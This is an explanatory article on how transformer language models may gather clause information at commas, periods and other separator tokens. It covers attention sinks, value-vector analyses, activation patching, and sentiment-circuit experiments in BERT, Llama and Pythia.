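# How transformers store context on punctuation and other separator tokens

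## How a later token can read a clause from its comma

Almost all large language models use the transformer, a neural network design in which attention carries information from one place in the text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside these networks, have found that information about a clause can gather at the comma or period that closes it. Later steps of the computation can then take the information from there instead of from the original words. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) traced this pattern for the sentiment of short texts and named it the summarization motif in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*.

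Heavy attention to a comma is not enough evidence that a later token is reading the clause from that comma, because the model may still copy almost nothing from it. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how attention works and of the experiments researchers run on it.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Take this text as the example:

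> The soup was cold, the bread was stale. Overall the meal was

If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the example has fourteen tokens. The comma is the fifth, the period the tenth, and the final "was" the fourteenth. The model has to predict the fifteenth, and a word like "terrible" fits better than "great".

At each of the fourteen positions, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that starts as an embedding of the token by itself. Every layer then adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of these dimensions, which leaves the rest free for later layers to write in. The comma's vector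 is as long as the one for "soup", although representing the comma itself takes very little of that room.

Each layer contains an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

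Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the same stream after attention adds its output. The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention can move information about "cold" to the last "was".

An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. To update position $t$, it compares the query at $t$ with the key at each position $j$ and turns the resulting scores into attention weights $\alpha_{tj}$, which are positive and add up to 1. It then sums the value vectors in those proportions:

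$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j$$

A final matrix transforms $o_t$, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$. The weight $\alpha_{tj}$ sets how much the head copies from position $j$, and the value vector $v_j$ is what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves.

The sum stops at $t$, so no position can take in anything from a later one. This restriction is called causal masking. *Lexico* (2024), a paper on compression, explains in its background section that software can compute the keys and values of earlier tokens once and store them, because they do not depend on later tokens. The store is called the KV cache, for "key" and "value". To generate the next token, the model computes a query for the newest position and applies it to the stored entries. When the model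 reaches the last "was", the comma's entry is the same as it was when the text stopped at "The soup was cold,".

The cache takes up a lot of memory. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) gives its size in bytes as $2LHTd_kb$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads, $T$ the number of tokens, $d_k$ the length of a key and $b$ the bytes per number. The 2 covers keys and values. For Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023 with 32 layers, 32 heads and keys of length 128, a text of 2,048 tokens needs about 1 GiB. That is about 0.5 MiB per token, whether the token is a comma or a noun. Researchers are therefore interested in whether some entries could stand in for others.

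### Two routes from "cold" to the last word

On the direct route, a head at the final "was" puts weight on "cold" and copies from its value vector. One step is enough.

The relayed route takes two attention steps. In some early layer, a head at the comma attends to "soup" and "cold" and adds what it copies to the comma's residual stream. The MLP at that position may then combine the pieces into something like "bad food", since being cold is a fault in soup but not in beer. In a later layer, a head at the final "was" attends to the comma and copies the result. This head can read the clause from the comma only if an earlier layer has written it there. In the first layer, value vectors come straight from the embeddings, so the comma after "cold" has the same value vector as it would have after "superb".

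Elhage and colleagues documented a similar relay in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Heads in the first layer copy information about each token to the position after it. A head in the next layer uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow again. The soup example has the same two-step structure, except that its second step copies the relayed information instead of using it to determine where to attend.

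Causal masking limits each relay point to information from its own position and earlier ones, so in general only a token at or after the end of a clause can hold information about the whole clause. The comma can draw on "The soup was cold" but on nothing after it. The period can draw on both clauses, either directly from their words or through the comma. The word "cold" could hold nearly as much as the comma here, but only because it happens to end its clause. If the clause were "The soup was cold but delicious", the position of "cold" could not hold information about "delicious", which comes later, but the comma still could.

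"Overall" and "meal" also come after both clauses, so a model could gather its summary at those tokens instead of at the comma, or in several places at once. An experiment has to intervene on the comma itself to show anything about the comma's role.

### The same weight with and without a summary

Suppose a head at the final "was" puts weight 0.4 on the comma, 0.1 on "cold", and the rest on tokens we can ignore. For simplicity, let each value vector have just two numbers. The first is negative for bad things and positive for good ones. The value vector at "cold" is (−2, 0), so the direct route contributes 0.1 × (−2, 0) = (−0.2, 0).

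If the comma's value vector is close to zero, say (0.02, −0.01), the comma contributes 0.4 × (0.02, −0.01) = (0.008, −0.004), which is almost nothing. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that receives a lot of weight but contributes little. If the comma's value vector is instead (−2, 0), the comma contributes (−0.8, 0), four times as much as "cold", and the last token has read a summary of the clause. The attention weight is 0.4 in both cases, so you can't tell them apart from a plot of the weights.

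*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) makes this point in general and proposes a better measure, the length of the value vector after the attention weight has scaled it. On that measure, the near-empty comma scores about 0.009 and the full one scores 0.8. But length only shows how much a head copies, not what the copied vector is about. A comma with the value vector (0, 2), which perhaps conveys that a clause has just ended, also scores 0.8 but contributes nothing about the soup.

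### Information present and information used

Probing is a way to find out what a vector holds. A researcher collects the residual stream vector at the comma for many sentences, labels each sentence by whether it praises or criticises the soup, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is present at the comma. Other decoding methods try to turn the vector back into text.

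A good score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model computed. If "soup" and "cold" can both be recovered from the comma's vector, a flexible classifier could learn that cold soup is bad even if the model never draws that conclusion there. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports this concern about complex probes, and the usual remedy is to use simple linear ones. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control in which the probe learns random labels. If it gets 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, the 35-point gap is the meaningful result.

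Even a careful probe can detect information that earlier processing left in the residual stream and that no later layer uses. To show that the model uses the information at the comma, researchers have to change the activation there and see whether the output changes.

That calls for a measure of the output. A transformer ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which a further step converts into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of one answer minus the score of its opposite. If "terrible" gets 5.0 and "great" gets 2.0:

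$$5.0 - 2.0 = 3.0$$

Tigges and colleagues average such logit differences over sets of positive and negative words, because many continuations would fit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. It registers small shifts that leave the top answer unchanged, and it avoids a problem with probabilities, where the same gain of 2 in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40 depending on the starting point. They also warn that a change in either logit can change the difference, and that crude damage to a model can look like a real effect because it lowers the logit of whichever answer the model favoured, so the individual logits are worth checking too.

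Activation patching replaces an activation, meaning any internal vector, with the corresponding one from a run on another text. In the soup example, we first run the model on a counterpart of the same length, "The soup was superb, the bread was fresh. Overall the meal was", and save the residual stream at the comma. We then run the model on the original text, overwrite the comma's vector with the saved one at a chosen layer, and compare the outputs. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the original text, −3.0 on the counterpart, and 1.5 in the patched run. The patch has moved the output (3.0 − 1.5) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.25, or a quarter of the way to the counterpart's, so the comma's vector clearly affects the answer. Because the texts differ only in their verdicts, the experiment traces the verdict and doesn't show how the model represents what the texts share, such as the soup or the English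 language.

Patching a word gives a result that is harder to interpret than patching a comma. If the vector at "cold" is replaced in an early layer, the comma will pick up the change, so the measured effect combines what later tokens read directly from "cold" with what they read through the comma. To separate the two, Tigges and colleagues patch one set of vectors while keeping others, such as the value vectors at commas, as they were before the patch. They can also freeze the attention weights, so that altering a comma doesn't change where the model attends.

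Ablation removes an activation's contribution without using a second text. Zero ablation replaces the vector with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Directional ablation removes only the component along one direction. For example, removing the good–bad component from a comma vector of (−2, 0.5) leaves (0, 0.5). Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching because ablation tends to put the network into less typical states, which may partly explain a drop in performance.

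### Necessity and sufficiency

Tokens are necessary for a task if removing their activations destroys performance, and sufficient if performance survives when only theirs are kept. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) applies the two tests to periods and question marks by zeroing either those tokens or all the others. Barez and colleagues give each test a score. Let the logit difference be 3.0 in the untouched model, 1.5 with the comma ablated, and 1.2 with everything except the comma ablated:

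$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{1.5}{3.0} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1.2}{3.0} = 0.4$$

The scores depend on the measure used to compute them. On a question with two possible answers, a fall in accuracy from 100% to 50% removes all performance above guessing, but the necessity formula returns only 0.5. A logit difference of zero, by contrast, does mean that the model no longer prefers either answer.

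A route can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient, as the soup example shows. Suppose that the final "was" can get the verdict from either "cold" or the comma. Each route is then sufficient but not necessary, because ablating the comma leaves the direct route intact, and ablating "cold" after the comma has read it leaves the verdict available at the comma. If the model instead needs both routes, ablating either one breaks the answer, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. In patching, copying vectors from the altered text into the original run tests what is necessary, and copying in the other direction tests what is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda caution against treating the two tests as mirror images.

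An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the comma. In some networks, other components also compensate for the ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components restored about 70% of the effect that an ablation had removed.

More practical evidence comes from the KV cache. *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (2026) uses the term eviction for selectively discarding the entries of tokens that seem less useful. Suppose that software evicts the words of both clauses but keeps the comma and the period, and the model still continues with "terrible". The remaining entries must then hold enough of the verdict. But if the eviction happens after the model has processed "Overall the meal", the entries for those words may already hold the verdict, since the clauses were still available when the model computed them. Eviction also changes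 the attention weights, unlike zeroing the comma's value vector, which removes the comma's contribution but leaves its weight at 0.4. When the comma is evicted, it drops out of the sum and the other weights grow to fill the gap, so "cold" goes from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. If developers trained the model with evictions in place, it may have learned to store summaries on separators because nothing else would remain, so the result would not prove that an ordinary model does the same.

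## Attention on delimiters, from BERT to attention sinks

Much of the early evidence on separators comes from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT has no causal mask, so each position can attend to the whole text, including what comes after it. It learned by filling in hidden words and by judging whether one passage follows another. BERT's software inserts a special token called CLS at the start of the input and another called SEP at the end of each passage.

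### Where BERT's heads attend

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 random Wikipedia segments through BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each segment was two consecutive paragraphs, with at most 128 tokens in total. Early heads attended to CLS, middle heads to SEP, and deep heads to periods and commas. These tokens often received more than half of a head's attention. In layers 6 to 10, SEP alone received over half of the attention. SEP appears twice in a segment, so it would receive about 1.6% if attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens.

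Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to SEP is a "no-op", the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. They doubt that SEP is a relay like the comma in the soup example, gathering information about a passage for other heads to read. Heads at SEP would have to attend broadly over the passage to gather that information, but they put more than 90% of their attention on the two SEP tokens. Heads with a known function also attend to SEP when that function doesn't apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP.

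They tested this with gradients, which measure how much BERT's error in predicting hidden words would change if an attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. The notation from the soup example helps to interpret this. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the error $L$ with respect to the head's output $o_t$, then

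$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{tj}} = g_t \cdot v_j$$

A value vector close to zero makes this product small, as the no-op reading requires. But a long value vector would also give a small product if it pointed in a direction that doesn't matter for predicting the hidden words.

The case for a no-op is weaker for periods and commas, because the 90% figure and the layer 8 example both concern SEP. Clark and colleagues note only that SEP and CLS appear in every input and are never masked during training, while periods and commas are the most common tokens after "the". That might explain why BERT treats all these tokens differently, but not what the deep heads gain from attending to a comma.

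### Two corrections to raw weights

Kobayashi and colleagues applied their length-based measure to the data from Clark's study. They write what a head would add to the residual stream for a token $x$ at full weight as

$$f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector and $W^O$ is the head's final matrix. Judged by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$, CLS, SEP, periods and commas generally contributed little, despite their large weights.

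The cancellation was much stronger for SEP than for punctuation. Kobayashi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between $\alpha$ and $\lVert f(x) \rVert$, which is −1 when one always falls as the other rises and 0 when they are unrelated. It was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for everything else. A heavy weight is therefore a fairly good sign that the head copies a short vector when it falls on SEP, but a poor one when it falls on a comma. Commas may also have short vectors because they are common, since rarer words across BERT's vocabulary had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

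The other correction, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that cannot affect a head's output. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, took the idea from earlier work by Brunner and colleagues and tested it on BERT. Let $A$ be the matrix of attention weights, with one row for each position that a head updates, and let $V$ contain the value vectors, one row per token. The head's output before its final matrix is $AV$. Some combinations of weights may produce nothing when they multiply $V$:

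$$\mathrm{LN}(V) = \{\,x : x^\top V = 0\,\}$$

This set is called the left null space of $V$. Splitting each row of $A$ into a part inside it, $A^{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $A^{\perp}$, gives

$$AV = (A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp})V = A^{\perp}V$$

and $A^{\perp}$ is the effective attention. The null space is certain to contain more than zero when the text has more tokens than a value vector has numbers. In BERT-base that means more than 64 tokens.

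Suppose a head puts weight 0.4 on each of two commas and 0.2 on "meal", with value vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). Each comma contributes a vector of length 0.8, so both score high on Kobayashi's measure. But the two contributions cancel, so the effective weights are 0, 0 and 0.2. A token whose value vector is exactly zero also gets an effective weight of zero, whatever its raw weight.

Sun and Marasović trained BERT-base on five language tasks and compared raw attention with effective attention. They used a classifier to sort attention maps by pattern, including the vertical stripes that mostly come from attention to delimiters. On a task that tests whether one sentence follows logically from another, maps with only vertical stripes made up 27.9% of the total under raw attention and 11.5% under effective attention. In the last layer, effective attention from CLS was lower than raw attention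 for SEP and punctuation and higher for nouns, pronouns and verbs, although SEP stayed prominent in sentiment classification. The weight on CLS itself did not fall, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues had found that its contribution was also small.

### Why an idle head must attend somewhere

The models in the rest of the literature are mostly decoders, which predict the next token and have a causal mask. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that in Llama-2-7B almost every head beyond the first two layers attends heavily to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. They introduced the term "attention sink" for this and traced it to softmax, the function that turns a head's scores $x_i$ into weights:

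$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. If ten tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.1 and the head copies an average of their value vectors. If one of the ten scores 5, it gets 148 / (148 + 9), or about 0.94, and each of the others gets about 0.006. When the high-scoring token also has a value vector near zero, the head adds almost nothing. Training can establish the first token as a sink more easily than one further on because every other token can attend to it.

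The sink matters even though the head copies little from it. Removing it in the example would raise each of the other weights from 0.006 to 0.11, and the head would start adding an average that the rest of the model wasn't trained to handle. Xiao and colleagues saw predictions collapse in Llama-2-13B when they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens in the KV cache. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158, compared with 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. They based their cache method, StreamingLLM, on this finding. When they replaced the first four tokens with newlines, perplexity was 5.60. The newlines worked because of their position, so this result doesn't show that newlines later in a text would act as sinks.

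If attention heads only need a way to add nothing, changing the softmax should provide one. Xiao and colleagues tried adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way still needed several initial tokens to keep its perplexity stable. Another model of that size, trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, needed only that token. A fixed score of 0 may be too low to draw enough attention weight, or initial tokens may do more than absorb spare weight.

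### The first delimiter as a second sink

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied how sinks form in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They trained it on sequences of characters in which each character usually depends only on the one before, with frequencies taken from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is instead a copy of the one before the trigger. The MLP learned the ordinary transitions and the head learned the copying. At trigger characters, the head attended to the preceding character. Everywhere else it was dormant and put its attention on a start token whose value vector was very short.

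According to Guo and colleagues, high attention weights and short value vectors occur together because each reinforces the other during training. A dormant head does the least harm when it attends to a token with little to copy, so training raises that token's attention score. Once the token gets most of the weight, anything left in its value vector would disturb the predictions, so training shrinks the vector. This makes the token an even better target. In their simplified model, the score grows as half the logarithm of training time. When they replaced softmax with a function that allows weights of zero, neither the sink nor the short vector formed.

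In Llama-2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 attends to sinks on Wikipedia text but not on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero clearly worsened predictions on code but made little difference on Wikipedia. Whether attention goes to a sink therefore depends on the head and the text as well as the token.

On ordinary prose, dormant heads in Llama-2-7B tend to have two sinks, the start token and the first delimiter in the text. OLMo-7B has no start token, and its sinks are the first word and the first delimiter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the only sink is the start token. Guo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training on code, where a semicolon or a newline can carry a lot of meaning and is less suitable as an empty target. They estimate that code made up at most 8% of Llama 2's training text (0.16 trillion tokens) and about 17% of Llama 3.1's (2.6 trillion). The models differ in many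 other ways, so this is a conjecture until someone trains otherwise identical models on different amounts of code.

The explanation also doesn't account for why the first delimiter becomes a sink and later ones don't. Part of the reason may be that more tokens can attend to an early delimiter than to a late one. Because of this difference, an experiment on the first period of a text in Llama-2-7B may be testing an unusual period.

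In OLMo, this second sink doesn't seem to depend on what comes before it. Guo and colleagues shuffled the tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and found that many heads still divided their attention between the first token and the first delimiter. A shuffled clause has no coherent meaning to summarise, so a good summary can't be why those heads attended to the delimiter.

Second sinks may not always be empty. With the intact sentence, the value vectors of both sinks in layer 24 became much shorter than the others during training. Guo and colleagues then repeated the analysis on 128 Wikipedia excerpts of eight tokens each, counting the two most attended tokens in each excerpt as sinks. In these excerpts, only the first token had much shorter value vectors than the rest. The second sink was not necessarily a delimiter, but the result shows that a token can draw a lot of attention and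 still have a value vector of ordinary length.

### Sink studies from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that tokens do copy something useful from sinks later in a text, a tag. They prove that a two-layer transformer can use such a tag to average the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 3, 5, SEP, 2, 4, the right answer is 3, the average of 2 and 4. In the first layer, the 2 and the 4 attend almost entirely to SEP and copy a large number from it into a spare coordinate. In the second layer, the last token attends only to tokens that have this large number, and averages 2 and 4. SEP has a long value vector, but the vector would be the same if the sequence began with 30 and 50, so the tag marks which tokens come after the separator and holds no information about what came before it.

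In Phi-3 Medium, an open model from 2024, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. Its outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. This shows that the tag marking a token's sink survives into deeper layers, but not that those layers use it. To look for evidence that they do, the researchers compressed the model with methods that preserve or destroy some of the sinks. The versions that lost sinks gained less from worked examples in the prompt. This is weak evidence, because compression can damage much else in the model.

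A separator can also affect attention elsewhere in the prompt. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to find a key among several and return its value. Attention to the correct key was 25% higher when newlines rather than spaces separated the examples. Clearer tags in the separator's value vectors might explain this, but swapping the separator also changes its key vectors and residual stream, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

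Some tokens, called secondary sinks, become sinks only partway through a model. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, looked for them in 11 model families, using solutions to mathematics problems as input. They found secondary sinks in many Qwen models and in several DeepSeek models built on Qwen, but not in Llama-3.1-8B. In a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, these tokens look ordinary until layer 22, where an MLP pushes their residual streams into nearly the same direction as the first token's and their value vectors become short. In Qwen3-14B, about 20% of the secondary sinks were newlines and about 4% were commas, and many others were digits. Secondary sinks lasted from 2 to 22 layers.

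Diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked positions over many steps, also have attention sinks. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that these sinks move from step to step and often fall on whitespace or on positions still to be filled. The sink consistently has the shortest value vector, as in ordinary decoders.

In translation models, one network reads the source sentence and another attends to it while writing the translation. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured this attention in the 600-million-parameter version of Meta's NLLB-200, for 1,000 English sentences translated into four African languages:

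| Target language | Special tokens | Language tags | Punctuation | Words and other content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 16.5% |
| Kikuyu | 86.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Somali | 82.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Luo | 85.7% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 9.2% |

Most of the attention on special tokens goes to the marker at the end of the source sentence, and punctuation gets very little. Mutisya and Mugane interpret the marker as a default target when no source word is relevant. However, their figures are raw attention weights, and the marker's position could also hold information about the whole sentence. Distinguishing these possibilities would require at least measuring the lengths of the value vectors, and preferably an intervention.

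### Changing a delimiter's value vector

Suppose a researcher replaces the comma's value vector $v_j$ with another vector $v'_j$ in one head, and leaves that head's attention weights alone. The head's output at a later position $t$ changes by

$$o'_t - o_t = \alpha_{tj}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

When a token's value vector is replaced, the change in the attention head's output depends on the raw attention weight and on the difference between the old and new vectors. If a comma acts as a sink, with weight 0.4 and a value vector near zero, setting that vector to zero changes almost nothing. Replacing it with a long vector from an unrelated token would change the output a lot, but only because the weight is high, so the result would reveal nothing about the comma's normal role.

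The more useful replacement is the same comma's vector from a matching text with the opposite verdict, such as the "superb" version of the soup example. The accounts then predict different results:

| Role of the comma | Value vector set to zero | Value vector from the text with the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Empty sink | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Tag | Later tokens lose the mark of the boundary | Almost no change, because the boundary is in the same place |
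| Store | Later tokens lose this route to the verdict | The output moves towards the opposite verdict |

Zeroing alone can't distinguish a tag from a store. Zhang and colleagues mention another explanation that it can't rule out, in which a sink supplies a constant vector that the model always adds. Removing that constant could do harm even though it holds no information about the soup. The swap distinguishes a store from these alternatives, and Tigges and colleagues used it to patch comma values in Pythia-2.8b.

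The measurements on BERT give less guidance here than they might seem to. The length of the weighted vector is exactly how much a head's output changes when the value vector goes to zero, but it doesn't predict the effect of a swap. Effective attention doesn't predict even the effect of zeroing. In the example with two cancelling commas, both have an effective weight of 0, yet zeroing one leaves the other's contribution uncancelled and changes the output by 0.8. Clark's gradients measure the effect of changing an attention weight. The gradient for a value vector is instead

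$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_t \alpha_{tj}\, g_t$$

which doesn't contain $v_j$ at all, and can be large for a token with an empty value vector if other tokens attend to it heavily.

### One comma as both sink and store

The architecture allows a comma to be a sink for some heads and a store for others, because each head has its own key and value matrices. Suppose the comma's residual stream contains (6, −2), where the first number marks the token as a sink and the second holds the verdict on the soup. One head may use the 6 to attend to the comma but have a value matrix that ignores both numbers. Another head in the same layer can copy the −2.

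The size of the sink component limits this. Before each attention module, the model rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length. If that length is 1, the verdict in (6, −2) becomes about −0.32. In (600, −2) it becomes about −0.003, and a head would need very large weights in its value matrix to recover it. Residual streams at strong sinks are lopsided in this way. Wong and colleagues found them at least ten times as long as those at ordinary tokens, so a strong sink is probably a poor store in the layers where the sink component dominates.

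A comma could still store context in one layer and act as a sink in another. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, a head in layer 15 could read the clause from a comma that becomes a sink at layer 22. Wong and colleagues didn't test for this, but their results allow it, because the future sinks have ordinary value vectors in the earlier layers. Averaging over all layers and heads would mix the two roles and could make such a comma look like only a sink. To detect both, a researcher would have to swap the comma's value vector in one head at a time and compare the effect with that head's attention weight.

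## Sentiment stored at commas and periods in Pythia-2.8b

The main experiment of this kind swaps the value vectors of commas and periods in Pythia-2.8b, an open model from 2023 with 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues first described the experiment in a 2023 preprint, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. The version they published in November 2024 adds results for more models and describes some of the experiments differently.

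Sentiment here means whether a text is positive or negative about something. "Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" counts a token as part of its summarization motif if the token holds sentiment that it doesn't express by itself, and if changing that sentiment changes the model's answer. The paper compares such tokens to BERT's CLS token, which developers use to classify a whole text. Pythia has no token for that purpose, so it must have learned to store any summary on a comma by training to predict the next token.

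### Fitting the sentiment direction

To follow sentiment through the network, Tigges and colleagues needed to measure it in a vector. They wrote short film reviews from one template, such as "I thought this movie was perfect, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", varying the adjective and the verb. They then collected the residual stream vectors at the adjectives and looked for the direction that best separates positive from negative ones. One simple method is to subtract the average vector of the negative adjectives from the average of the positive ones.

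Another method, distributed alignment search (DAS), fits the direction by its effect on the output. Let $a$ be the vector at the adjective in one review, $a'$ the vector in a review with the opposite verdict, and $d$ a direction of length 1. A patch along $d$ alone gives

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - (a\cdot d)\,d + (a'\cdot d)\,d$$

DAS adjusts $d$ until this patch pushes the model's answers as far as possible towards the opposite verdict.

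In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, five methods found similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.70 to nearly 1 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0). Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02. The DAS direction also affected predictions on text unlike the template. In Pythia-1.4b, patching along it in a single layer reversed the predicted sentiment of 53.5% of phrases from real film reviews. In Pythia-2.8b, removing it at every token and layer cut accuracy on longer reviews from 100% to 57% (guessing would give 50%).

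### The word "movie" in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues first saw signs of the motif in GPT-2 small, on the same template reviews. When the model completes "This movie is", some heads at "is" read the adjective and verb directly, but others read the second "movie", the token just before "is". The first "movie" couldn't store the sentiment because it comes before the adjective and verb.

They used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another and leaves the rest of the run alone. They started with the heads whose direct effect on the output was largest, looked at where those heads attend, and worked backwards. This gave a circuit of nine heads, where 8.5 means head 5 of layer 8:

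| What the heads do | Heads |
|---|---|
| Copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie" | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 |
| Read mainly the second "movie" from the final position | 8.5, 9.10 |
| Read both "movie" and the adjective | 9.2 |
| Read the adjective and verb directly | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 |

Patching the paths from 7.1 and 7.5 into the heads that read "movie" shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. These shifts are modest, but patching the same kind of path at other positions had no comparable effect. The template also has a comma and a period after the sentiment words, but GPT-2 small doesn't seem to store sentiment at either here, so the motif doesn't depend on punctuation.

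Tigges and colleagues patched the circuit's inputs at the adjective and verb, which reversed the answer in 97% of cases and lowered the logit difference by 75%. Patching only along the sentiment direction reversed the answer in 58.3% of cases and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%. Most of the information the circuit uses therefore lies along that direction, though a substantial part does not.

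### The comma after "John hates parties"

Tigges and colleagues also wrote stories about two characters to test how a model keeps several opinions apart, which a review with a single opinion can't show. One story might begin "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible." The next sentence says that Mary loves parties and joins them whenever possible. Both characters then receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very". The researchers measured the difference between the model's logits for "excited" and "nervous". Before they tried other model families, Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model they had found that could do this task.

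Five heads had the largest direct effect on the answer. From the final position, these heads attended most to the second "John" or to "feels", which come just before it. At those two tokens, other heads and some of the same five attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties", and less to the words in the phrase. This was true of both raw attention and attention weighted by the length of the value vectors, so the comma isn't just an empty sink for these heads.

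Sentiment can thus take at least three attention steps to reach the answer. It goes from "hates" to the comma, from the comma to "John" or "feels", and from there to "very". This path is longer than the one in the soup example because the second "John" is also a summary token.

Path patching supports the middle step. For heads 12.2 and 12.17, which write to "John" and "feels", patching what they receive from the comma positions did more damage than patching what they receive from elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the comma-reading heads rely "partially" on the comma, then changed this to "primarily" in the published version. They did not trace in detail the heads that write sentiment to the comma, so the first step is less well documented than the other two.

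The heads that read sentiment were somewhat specialised. Some responded mostly to patching the phrases, others mostly to patching the commas, and one responded strongly to both. There would probably be less separation if heads simply attended to whichever token carried the most sentiment.

The two-character design also suggests that a comma stores both a preference and whose preference it is. A head at the second "John" has to attend to John's comma and not Mary's. The easiest way to do this would be for the comma's key vector to identify John and its value vector to hold his dislike of parties. The experiments in the next part change the value vectors and leave the attention weights alone, so they test only how the model uses the preference.

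### Swapping value vectors with attention held fixed

For each story, Tigges and colleagues made a second version in which John loves parties and Mary hates them. They then patched value vectors from one version into the other in three ways.

In one experiment, they swapped the value vectors in the phrases before the commas, such as "John hates parties", but kept the punctuation's original value vectors so that the commas couldn't pass on the changed preference. In another, they swapped only the punctuation's value vectors. In a third, they swapped all the value vectors.

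In all three experiments, they froze the attention weights. Otherwise, a swap could make heads in later layers attend less to the comma, and the swap would seem to have little effect even if those heads normally rely on the comma.

Swapping the words reduced the logit difference by 38%, swapping the punctuation reduced it by 37%, and swapping everything reduced it by 75%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that half of the phrases' effect on the answer passes through punctuation. The tables have no error bars, and they report using only the first 16 prompts where computing power was limited, so the one-point gap isn't meaningful. But the two effects are clearly similar in size and add up to the total.

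The preprint and the published version disagree about which punctuation was swapped. The preprint reports −37% for patching "the two commas alone", while the published version gives the same figure for two commas and two periods. The identical figure suggests that the published version corrects the description rather than reporting a new experiment. If the published description is right, the result doesn't separate the effect of the comma from that of the period. The period comes after "avoids them whenever possible", so it can also carry information from a second expression of the same dislike.

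The percentages can also be read in two ways. In their glossary, Tigges and colleagues define a measure on which 100% means that the logit difference has changed sign but kept its size. Elsewhere they use the ordinary percentage change, on which the same reversal would be −200%. The ordinary percentage fits the results better, because one of the other models reached −181%, which on the glossary's scale would be far beyond the counterpart's own answer.

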